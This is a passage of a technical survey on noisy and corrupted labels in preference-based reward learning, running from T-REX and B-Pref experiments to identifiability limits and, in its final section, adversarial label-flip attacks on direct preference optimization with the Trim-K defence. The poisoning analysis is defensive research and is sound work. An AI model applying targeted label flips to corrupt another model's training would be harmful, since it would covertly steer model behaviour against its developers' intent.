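*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this noise in reward learning. Its method, T-REX, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, then trains an agent on it, aiming to beat the best demonstration. The noise test used Hopper, a simulated robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues recorded an agent at many points in its training and kept the nine worst trajectories. The best of the nine covered a distance of 3.7. With the correct ranking, T-REX reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward.

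The T-REX paper tested the effect of noise by sorting the trajectories by true return and swapping random neighbours, with more swaps for higher noise levels. It measured noise as the share of pairs still in the right order, which is a better measure than the number of swaps, and averaged nine runs per level. Performance declined gradually as noise increased, and T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or five or six of the 36 pairs that nine trajectories make.

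The result is little evidence about the effect of 15% random flips, because neighbour swaps rarely change the labels that separate the worst runs from the best. However, T-REX trains on some noisy labels even when the ranking is perfect. Each 50-step excerpt it trains on is given the rank of its trajectory, and an excerpt from the better run is sometimes worse than the one it is compared with.

Brown and colleagues also ranked the trajectories by when the agent produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. Agents sometimes get worse during training, so this order contains errors that nobody introduced on purpose. On the same nine Hopper trajectories, T-REX still reached 10.7, nearly three times the best demonstration.

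*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) describes its noise test as similar to Brown and colleagues', but it flips comparisons between excerpts at random instead of swapping neighbours in the ranking. Its method learned near-expert behaviour on a door-opening task with noise levels of up to 60%. If 60% of the labels were actually reversed, most were wrong, so they can't explain the success. The researchers suggest that the preferences only shape the reward, while an expert's recorded behaviour determines what counts as optimal.

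### Crowdworkers instead of artificial swaps

Brown and colleagues then replaced the artificial noise with human judgements. For each of eight Atari games, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos from twelve demonstrations and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, and the most common answer became the training label. They dropped pairs with a tie or a "Not Sure" majority, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

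The paper's text puts the accuracy of these labels at 63% to 88%, although its own table gives 58.6% for Enduro. The scores are for the best of three training runs:

| Game | Label accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
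| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games when the ranking was correct, and on five with crowd labels. It fell short on Enduro and Pong only with crowd labels, and on Hero in both cases.

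Label accuracy doesn't predict these results well. The crowd got 34 of 54 labels right on Beam Rider and 34 of 58 on Enduro, yet T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score on Beam Rider and scored almost nothing on Enduro. The way T-REX chose training excerpts may explain part of this difference. On every game except Enduro, the excerpt from the higher-ranked trajectory came no earlier in the game than the excerpt from the lower-ranked one. Brown and colleagues say that this encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. It would do so even if the labels were random, so some of the success on Beam Rider may not come from the crowd's judgements. Training on random labels would have tested this.

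The crowd's errors also differ in kind from those in the Hopper test, because each pair had its own majority vote and the labels could form cycles. The 15% tolerance on Hopper therefore can't be compared directly with the error rates of 12% to 41% on Atari.

### Corrupted rankings of chatbot answers

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) later apply similar noise to language models in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They observe that flipping has no single natural counterpart for a full ranking, and test two, using data with four ranked chatbot answers per prompt. "Near-tie" noise swaps the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, which partly answers the objection that Mallows noise ignores values. "Top-rank" noise moves a lower-ranked answer to first place.

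Wu and colleagues trained on the corrupted rankings and tested on clean ones. They scored the models by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for ordinary training on full rankings. The column of wrong pairs is an addition, and assumes that top-rank noise is equally likely to promote any of the three lower answers:

| Noise | Rankings corrupted | Pairs wrong | τ, Qwen3-0.6B | τ, Qwen3-8B |
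|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.288 | 0.362 |
| Near-tie | 40% | 7% | 0.268 | 0.348 |
| Near-tie | 100% | 17% | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Top-rank | 40% | 13% | 0.243 | 0.321 |
| Top-rank | 100% | 33% | 0.119 | 0.103 |

When the same share of rankings is corrupted, top-rank noise makes about twice as many pairs wrong as near-tie noise, so comparing the two this way makes top-rank noise look much worse. Corrupting 40% of the rankings by promotion did almost exactly as much damage as corrupting all of them by near-tie swaps, and the shares of wrong pairs were similar. The collapse came only when every ranking had the wrong winner.

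Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the Plackett–Luce model behind their training loss. The model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. A wrong winner corrupts the first choice, which involves all four answers. Swapping nearly tied answers often leaves most of the order intact.

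Researchers can also corrupt the values used to build a ranking. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains a reward model on preferences ranked by strength and tests the effect of noise by shuffling the strength values among a chosen share of the preferences. A shuffled value can move a preference to any place in its ranking. With half of the values shuffled, the method did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but a variant that ranked only two preferences at a time was much more robust.

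The researchers acknowledge that Mallows noise would be more realistic, but they avoided it partly because it makes rankings of different lengths hard to compare. In the five-item example, φ = 0.224 makes 10% of pairs wrong. The same φ makes 18% of pairs wrong in rankings of two items and under 5% in rankings of twelve.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* applies a similar kind of noise to ratings, moving a share of trajectories one rating class up or down with equal probability. As with neighbour swaps, the errors are small, but this noise can change how many trajectories each class contains. On a pendulum-balancing task, the paper's method was more robust to this noise than an earlier rating-based method.

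### What a check for contradictions can find

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use cycles to find errors by language models that judge other models' answers. They had each judge compare all pairs among four answers and found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases. If errors were independent, a flip rate of only 2% to 3% would produce that many. But Liu and colleagues note that consistent errors, such as always preferring the longer answer, create no cycles, so the true error rate may be far higher.

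Their remedy is to find the order that conflicts with the fewest comparisons and drop the comparisons that disagree with it. Under Mallows noise, that order is the most likely clean ranking. But if the data contain only one ranking of the items, that order is the ranking itself, wrong pairs included. Correcting it requires several independent rankings of the same items, or other evidence about their quality.

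Researchers also disagree about whether a cycle is always an error. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and the researchers take this as a sign that most cycles are noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that random error around a single ranking cannot explain the cycles in language models' choices. The cycles remained statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset, even after the researchers controlled for effects such as presentation order.

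The improvement from removing cycles is weak evidence that they were noise, because a method that needs a single ranking may do better without cycles, whatever caused them. A judge who compares A with B on accuracy, B with C on clarity and C with A on tone can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Deleting one of those comparisons would remove a real preference.

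## What if errors depend on what is being judged?

Swapping neighbours in a ranking makes errors more likely between items of similar rank, but rank is only a rough guide to how hard a comparison is. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts two pairs of chatbot answers. In one pair, an answer changes the time the user asked for from 10 AM to 2 PM, so annotators will almost always prefer the other answer. In the other pair, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and annotators could reasonably choose either. A fixed flip rate treats both pairs alike, whereas item-dependent noise gives each pair its own error probability. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data typically contain item-dependent noise, because ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's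 own, except where a source is named.)

### Close calls and obvious choices

The usual model of such errors adds one number to the Bradley–Terry model, the rationality constant β:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(R_A-R_B)\big).$$

If the reward gap between two clips is Δ, the annotator errs with probability σ(−β|Δ|). The annotator chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the better clip more reliably as β grows. Sun and colleagues used this model for their simulated annotator.

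| Annotator | Errors at a gap of 0.5 | Errors at a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 43.8% | 7.6% |
| β = 1 | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| β = 2 | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| Fixed flip rate of 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose half the pairs have the small gap and half the large one. The annotator with β = 1 gets 19% of them wrong, nearly twice as many as the annotator with the fixed flip rate, but loses less reward by choosing the worse clip: an average of 0.11 points per pair, compared with 0.275. A β-rational annotator loses at most about 0.28/β per pair on average, whatever the gap, while the loss from fixed flips grows in proportion to the gap.

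The error rate for a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, an annotator with β = 1 makes as few errors as one with β = 10 did before. Longer clips have a similar effect, because their total rewards tend to differ by more. Two studies that both use β = 1 may therefore have very different error rates.

### The six simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from comparisons that includes β-rational choice among several kinds of imperfect teacher. Each teacher knows the true reward $r_t$ at every step of a clip with H steps. It gives the clip a score

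$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t,$$

prefers clip A to clip B with probability $\sigma(\beta(S_A-S_B))$, and then reverses its answer with probability ε. When γ is below 1, later steps count for more. Every teacher except the oracle differs from it in one setting.

| Teacher | Setting | What the teacher does | Wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher return | No |
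| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs | Yes |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Errs on 10% of pairs, close or not | Yes |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no label if both returns are below the threshold | No, but fewer pairs get labels |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls the clips equal if their returns differ by less than the threshold | No, but some choices become ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Sometimes, by a consistent rule |

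(The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for the mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

The two thresholds change as the robot learns, because Lee and colleagues set both to a tenth of what the robot currently earns in an average clip. If the robot averages 400 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 20 on average, so both thresholds are 2.

The myopic teacher makes no random errors, but it can still prefer the clip with the lower true return. Suppose a robot in clip A earns one point per step for 40 steps and then lies on the floor for 10. In clip B it lies on the floor for 35 steps and then earns one point per step for 15. Clip A has the higher return, 40 to 15, but its myopic score is lower, 3.4 to 7.9, so the teacher picks B every time.

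Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, skipped pairs and ties were more useful than the oracle's perfect labels. One likely reason is that a tie shows that the difference between two clips is small, while an oracle label shows only which clip is better.

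On the same task, the researchers got the best results by asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, even though the equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. A fixed flip rate produces the same share of wrong labels whichever pairs the learner asks about, but β-rational errors become more common when it asks about close pairs. An experiment that uses only fixed flips can therefore make asking about uncertain pairs look more effective than it would be with people who make more mistakes on close pairs.

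In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used two of these teachers to train a simulated arm to press a button. PEBBLE succeeded 71.8% of the time with the stochastic teacher. Another method, MRN, succeeded 16.0% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped and 2.3% when 15% were. The PEBBLE result isn't comparable with the MRN results, because the methods and length of training differ and the stochastic teacher's error rate on this task is unclear. When the researchers gave the learner a rough hand-written reward to start from, it succeeded 98.8% of the time at 10% flips and 46.0% at 15%.

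### A separate flip probability for every pair

Li and colleagues put such errors into a general form. In place of the fixed flip rate ε, they use N(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the label for trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ flips. If N is the same for all pairs, this is random flipping, which Li and colleagues call uniform noise. They test four ways of making N depend on the pair:

- **Similarity noise** makes errors more likely when the trajectories are alike. One example is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between them. The "distance" version measures d on the full trajectories, and the "VAE" version measures it on compressed descriptions from a neural network.
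- **Magnitude noise** depends on the difference m in the average force at the robot's joints, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and confuse people. The formula is N = σ(s log(1 + |m|)), where s is the sign of m.
- **Margin noise** ranks the pairs by how close their returns are according to the current reward model, then flips the closest ones until it reaches the chosen error rate.
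- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by α times a similarity or magnitude score plus 1 − α times the margin score.

As printed, the formula for magnitude noise gives an average flip rate of 50% when the trajectories are in random order, because reversing the order turns N into 1 − N. The experiments used lower rates, so the researchers presumably rescaled N or flipped only the pairs with the highest scores.

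Margin noise is also harsher than ordinary uncertainty because it mislabels every one of the closest pairs, whereas a person who cannot tell two clips apart and guesses is still right half the time. If guessing were the only source of error, annotators would have to guess on 80% of the pairs to get 40% of the labels wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* makes flips likelier for chatbot answers with similar reward scores and rescales the probabilities to average 20% or 40%. At 40%, either most pairs are close to coin tosses or some labels are wrong more often than right.

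### The same error rate with different results

Li and colleagues tested these rules on three simulated robots that had to walk or run, at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting. The learner was RIME, which filters out or reverses labels that its reward model finds implausible. These are the final returns at 40%, with standard deviations across runs:

| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
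|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 ± 104 | 309 ± 102 | 102 ± 25 |
| Distance | 360 ± 166 | 270 ± 161 | 89 ± 53 |
| VAE | 94 ± 90 | 212 ± 107 | 130 ± 45 |
| Magnitude | 271 ± 221 | 114 ± 68 | 107 ± 56 |
| Margin | 113 ± 125 | 2 ± 5 | 120 ± 93 |
| Distance and margin | 170 ± 170 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 91 ± 46 |
| Magnitude and margin | 90 ± 64 | 79 ± 73 | 58 ± 33 |

On HalfCheetah, margin noise stopped the robot from learning, while uniform noise at the same rate left it with a return of 309. That difference is far larger than the spread between runs. On Walker, distance noise did much less harm than uniform noise, but the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is weaker evidence given how many noise types and tasks the researchers compared. Most of the Quadruped differences are too small to interpret.

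The update rule for a reward model helps to explain both results. Suppose the model computes rewards as a weighted sum of features φ. After a label that says A is better than B, training changes the weights in proportion to

$$\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)\big)\,(\varphi_A-\varphi_B).$$

The first factor is large when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label, and the second is large when the clips look different. Distance noise mislabels similar clips, so the second factor is small and each error does little harm. Li and colleagues give a related explanation, that similar trajectories usually have similar rewards. Margin noise mislabels clips with similar predicted returns, but these clips can look very different. The second factor can then be large, and there may be no correct labels on similar pairs to counteract the errors. Early in training, the predictions are also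 poor, so a pair with nearly equal predicted returns may have very different true returns.

Uniform noise often corrupts the labels of obvious pairs, for which both factors are large, so its errors are harmful but conspicuous. A filter that flags labels that contradict the model's confident predictions can catch these errors, but not those from margin noise, because the model's predictions for those pairs are uncertain.

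Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, which has no filter, and the differences between noise types largely disappeared. At 40% noise on HalfCheetah, PEBBLE's return was 234 ± 145 under uniform noise and 188 ± 158 under margin noise. On Walker, it was 127 ± 66 under uniform noise and 94 ± 48 under distance noise, whereas RIME's return was higher under distance noise. The large differences in the table therefore depend heavily on how RIME handles each kind of error. Under margin noise on HalfCheetah, the filter seems to have done much more harm than good.

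Across the whole experiment with RIME, noise that depended on the items (including an adversarial version) gave a lower average return than uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The hybrids were often the most damaging. However, for the hybrid of magnitude and margin noise, the researchers tried several values of α and reported an "optimum" that varied by task and error rate. If they chose the most damaging values, the search accounts for part of the gap.

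At least one of three methods without a filter beat RIME in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, 63% of the Walker settings and 56% of the Quadruped settings. If all four methods were equally good, each would be beaten by at least one other 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME did badly only on HalfCheetah.

Even the ranking of the noise types depends on the task. Li and colleagues also trained a robot arm with RIME. On a hammering task with 10% noise, the return was 1,378 under distance noise and 4,058 under uniform noise. Distance noise had done little harm on Walker, but small differences in position may matter more when a robot has to hit a nail. On a button-pressing task with 40% noise, the return was 2,907 under magnitude noise, 1,238 under uniform noise and 68 under margin noise.

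### A vision-language model as the teacher

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compared images from CartPole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, and from a task where a robot arm moves a football into a goal. For comparison, the researchers trained with uniform flips at each model's error rate.

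| Task | Model size (billion parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row shows that labels can be useful even when almost half of them are wrong. Li and colleagues found that most of the errors were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. If the model had labeled close pairs at random and all the others correctly, an error rate of 45.8% would mean that 92% of the pairs were close. The other 8%, the pairs with the largest differences, would all have correct labels. Uniform flips at the same rate would mislabel almost half of those pairs.

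In the second row, by contrast, uniform flips at 7% errors gave a better return than the model's own labels. The results for the two larger models come from single runs, so repeating them could easily change the order. On the football task, no robot learned to score reliably, and the 72-billion-parameter model produced a lower return than the 32-billion one despite making fewer errors. The experiment shows that the location of errors can matter more than their number, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

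### Mislabeled and uncertain preferences

Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse fixed flips and close-call errors side by side for language models that train directly on preferences. Their two definitions are:

- In an **ε-mislabeled** dataset, each preference flips with probability ε.
- In an **ω-uncertain** dataset, the label favours the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where Δ is the true reward gap.

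The second is β-rational choice with ω = 1/β, so a larger ω means more errors.

Im and Li study a simplified problem in which each example is either positive or negative, and the correct answer depends on which. They assume that the language model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters on a sphere. Let N be the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions and γ a measure of how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops early, then with high probability the trained model's error rate on new examples is at most

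$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{provided that}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The bound on the error doesn't contain ε, so flips do almost no harm until ε gets close to one half, and the safe range widens as N grows. The expected error rises roughly linearly as ε approaches 0.5, where it is exactly one half. For loose clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Angluin and Laird found the same 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor in 1988. The same guarantee holds for uncertain data, with a matching noise rate in place of ε and a small correction that shrinks as d grows.

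The full theorem has conditions that no realistic dataset meets. It requires cos φ to be below one fifth and tan φ to be at most √(log N), where 2φ is the angle between the cluster centres. The first condition puts the clusters more than 156° apart, and the two together require about 26 billion examples. Im and Li's measurements for Llama-3.1-8B imply angles of only about 2° and 8° in the two datasets they tested. Support for their conclusions at ordinary dataset sizes therefore has to come from the experiments.

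The first experiment used 200 to 2,000 points from two artificial clusters to train a linear model, averaging 100 runs per setting. Tight clusters and larger datasets kept accuracy high over a wider range of flip rates. The second experiment fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and one about willingness to make acausal trades. The model's internal representations of positive and negative statements were 5.1 units apart in the first set and 18.3 in the second. Over ten runs, accuracy on the second set stayed high at flip rates where accuracy on the first had already begun to fall linearly. The trends were the same for mislabeled and uncertain data, and for three different training losses.

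To compare the two noise models fairly, Im and Li searched for the value of ω that produced each average flip rate. A rate of 20% required ω = 3.7 for the first dataset and 20.3 for the second. So the same ω would have produced far more errors in one dataset than in the other, which is the problem of units described above.

Im and Li also expect their result to hold when each example has its own flip probability, with ε as the average. This is plausible only if the flip probabilities are unrelated to the examples' features. Suppose annotators reverse every label on one topic that makes up 10% of the data. The average flip rate is 10%, but the model will learn the reversed labels for that topic, and more data from the same annotators will make it more confident in them.

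### Bias or preference?

In that example, the labels don't show whether the annotators are wrong about the topic or just hold an unusual view. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study how well a learner can do when error rates may vary with both the item and its clean label. The labels then reveal only how often an item is labeled positive, which depends on three unknowns: the probability that its clean label is positive and its own two error rates.

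Suppose annotators compare a long chatbot answer with a short one and choose the long one 70% of the time. One explanation is that the long answer is better in 70% of such pairs and nobody makes mistakes. Another is that each answer is better half the time, and annotators choose the long one whenever it is better but also in 40% of the cases where it is worse. Both produce the same labels. The chatbot should write longer answers if the first explanation is true but not if the second is. Collecting more of these labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

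This ambiguity would matter less if people's errors mostly cancelled out. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two human feedback datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions.

Im and Grigas prove that this ambiguity limits every learning method. If the two error rates add up to at most ρ for every item, a learner that ignores the noise has an error rate at most 3ρ higher than one trained on clean labels, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. At ρ = 0.05, the noise therefore adds at most 15 percentage points of error in the long run. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method has excess error proportional to the average noise rate. So without clean labels or strong assumptions, no correction can beat ignoring the noise by more than a constant factor in the worst case.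 This limit applies to methods that estimate a flip probability for each pair, such as the one in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), so any success they have must come partly from their assumptions about how errors depend on the pair.

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that even constant error rates cannot be identified without some assumption. The landing judge from earlier sections passes 20% of bad landings and fails 10% of good ones. If every landing is clearly good or clearly bad, the observed pass rates are 90% and 20%. A perfect judge would produce the same rates if 90% of the landings in one group and 20% in the other were good. One solution is to use anchor points, which are items whose clean label is known with certainty. If a landing is certainly good and the judge passes such landings 90% of the time, the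 false-negative rate must be 10%. But when error rates vary freely, the rate at an anchor point cannot be used to infer the rates for other items, and Im and Grigas show that their limit remains even if anchor points exist.

When the flip rate depends on the item but not on its clean label, the best pass-or-fail decisions don't change as long as every item's flip rate stays below one half, as with random flipping. Im and Grigas credit this result to Menon and colleagues (2018). β-rational errors meet the one-half condition whenever the two clips differ in reward, but margin noise violates it on every pair it flips.

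Item-dependent flips can still put the items in the wrong order, which a single flip rate never does to the exact probabilities. If a landing in fog is 90% likely to be good and the flip rate there is 40%, its observed pass rate is 58%. A landing in clear weather that is 70% likely to be good appears better, because with a flip rate of 5% its observed pass rate is 68%. In comparisons, flips can also hide the size of the reward gap. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with no flips, or 5 with a flip rate of about 27%. We can't tell from the labels whether the preference is mild, or strong but carelessly recorded.

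Collecting several labels for each item can supply some of the missing information. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) proves that 2C − 1 labels per item are enough for C classes, and that fewer are not. For pass-or-fail labels this means three. Three labels can contain zero, one, two or three passes, and the frequencies of these four outcomes provide three independent numbers, enough to solve for the clean probability and the two error rates. But the calculation assumes the labels are independent given the clean label. If three annotators all like long answers, or notice the same flaw in the item, their agreement looks like evidence of quality.

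*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the extreme case, in which a learner is told exactly how a person will act in every situation and has to infer what the person values. The learner must infer both a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

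Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such strange planners. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are almost equally simple. In comparisons, likewise, rewards of 3 and 1 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of −3 and −1 with β = −1. The second set of values describes an annotator who tends to pick the worse clip. Every method in this section excludes that reading by assuming that β is positive or that errors are less common than correct answers. These assumptions are sensible, but no number of comparisons can confirm them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they cannot come from observation alone.

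## What changes if someone chooses which labels to corrupt?

Most of the noise models so far give each label a probability of being wrong. Adversarial corruption has no probabilities, only a budget: someone may change up to K labels, or up to a fraction ε of the records, and may study the whole dataset before choosing. A guarantee for random flipping holds on average or with high probability, so it can neglect rare, unlucky patterns of errors. A guarantee against a budget has to hold for every possible choice, including the worst one. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

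### Two flips out of ten

Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons of clips from two robots, X and Y. Eight compare two clips of the same robot, so only the other two show which robot is better, and X wins both. Someone who chooses to flip those two labels reverses the ranking. If two labels are flipped at random instead, there are 45 possible pairs, and only one reverses the ranking. Another 16 leave the robots tied, and in the remaining 28 X still wins both comparisons.

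More data helps against random flips but not against an adversary who can flip the same fraction of labels. With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, 200 compare X with Y. Flipping 20% of all labels at random reverses about 40 of those, which leaves X ahead by about 160 to 40. An adversary who can also flip 20% of all labels could reverse all 200, and needs to reverse only 101 to put Y ahead.

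No learning method can repair this from the labels alone, because the ten labels look the same whether X is better and someone flipped two of them or Y is better and nobody flipped any. A guarantee therefore has to assume that the data contain more evidence on each important question than the corruption budget can overturn. Researchers call this a coverage assumption.

### How the guarantees depend on coverage

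*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) proves such guarantees for an agent that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The attacker may rewrite both the recorded behaviour and the labels in a fraction ε of the records. It assumes that the untouched preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

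Their method estimates the weights θ from the part of the data that fits together best:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n\in S}\log P_\theta(o_n\mid x_n).$$

Here $o_n$ is the observed label of comparison n, $x_n$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features, and S is the subset of comparisons to keep. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between dropping the fraction ε of comparisons that the current weights fit worst and refitting the weights to the rest, and it stops when the fit barely improves. When coverage is weak, many reward functions fit about equally well, so the method keeps a set of them and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

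The bound on the reward that the agent loses depends on what the data cover:

| What the data must cover | How the bound grows with ε | Bound at ε = 1%, relative to ε = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which trajectories' features can differ | Almost in proportion to ε | 36% |
| Only the directions that matter for the target behaviour | ε^(1/4) | 71% |
| The same, with a further limit on how much the target relies on thinly covered directions | √ε | 50% |

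The first row also requires the measure of coverage to be at least five times ε, which formalizes the need for more evidence than the corruption budget can overturn. Real data rarely meet this requirement. In the second row, a fourfold cut in corruption lowers the bound by less than a third, partly because the algorithm has to estimate slopes from noisy values. For the third row, Mandal and colleagues built a routine that returns the slopes directly.

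*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several agents with different preferences. Each record holds one label per agent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The error is the total that the agents could still gain by deviating. With full coverage, the bound on this error again grows almost in proportion to ε, and also in proportion to the number of agents.

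If coverage is partial, data on the equilibrium alone are not enough for any guarantee, because confirming that no agent gains by deviating requires evidence about deviations. The data must also cover each agent's possible deviations while the others keep to the equilibrium. The bound then grows with √ε, and it is not known whether any method could do better. Computing the equilibrium is intractable, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm, with the same √ε rate, for a looser kind of equilibrium in which agents may coordinate their actions. They have not tested any of the algorithms in experiments.

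### A defence for direct preference optimization

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can flip up to K of N preference labels but can't alter the answers. The defender sees only the resulting dataset and knows an upper limit on K, but has no clean labels and doesn't know the attacker's aim.

The defence relies on a property of models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a label changes the gradient, the quantity that drives each training step, by an amount that doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. Let v be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers, z the strength of the model's preference for the chosen one, and β a constant of the training method. The pair contributes $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ to the gradient before the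 flip and $\beta\sigma(z)v$ after it, a difference of βv.

The size of that difference, s = β‖v‖, is also the same whichever answer the label favours, so the defender can calculate how much harm flipping each pair could do, even without knowing which pairs the attacker flipped. The method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those K pairs but gives them less weight.

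With the pairs sorted so that $s_1$ is the largest, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the one for clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

The first term is the harm from deleting data, and the second is the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final model can drift only a limited distance.

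However, the formula doesn't show that trimming helps. Without trimming, K flips can change the gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j/N$, which is one part of the first term, so the explicit bound with trimming is never lower than the bound without it. (This comparison is this reference's own.) A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual effect of deletion, which can be much smaller if the deleted pairs resemble the rest.

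Only tests can show whether trimming works. The main test used 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments and flipped 30% of the labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test. The score measures how far a model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverge from those of a model trained on the original labels, so 0 means full recovery. The "penalty" rows include a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

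| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest s | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Flips that the attacker aimed at a target did seven times as much damage to ordinary training as the same number of random flips. The correction for random flips, which was given the true rate of 30%, was the best method in the second column and by far the worst in the last.

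Trim-K's success in the third column is close to guaranteed, because that attacker flips exactly the pairs that the defence deletes. In the last column, Trim-K deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. This lowered the share of wrong labels from 30% to 25% but also removed nearly 28,000 correct ones, and the result was worse than with no defence.

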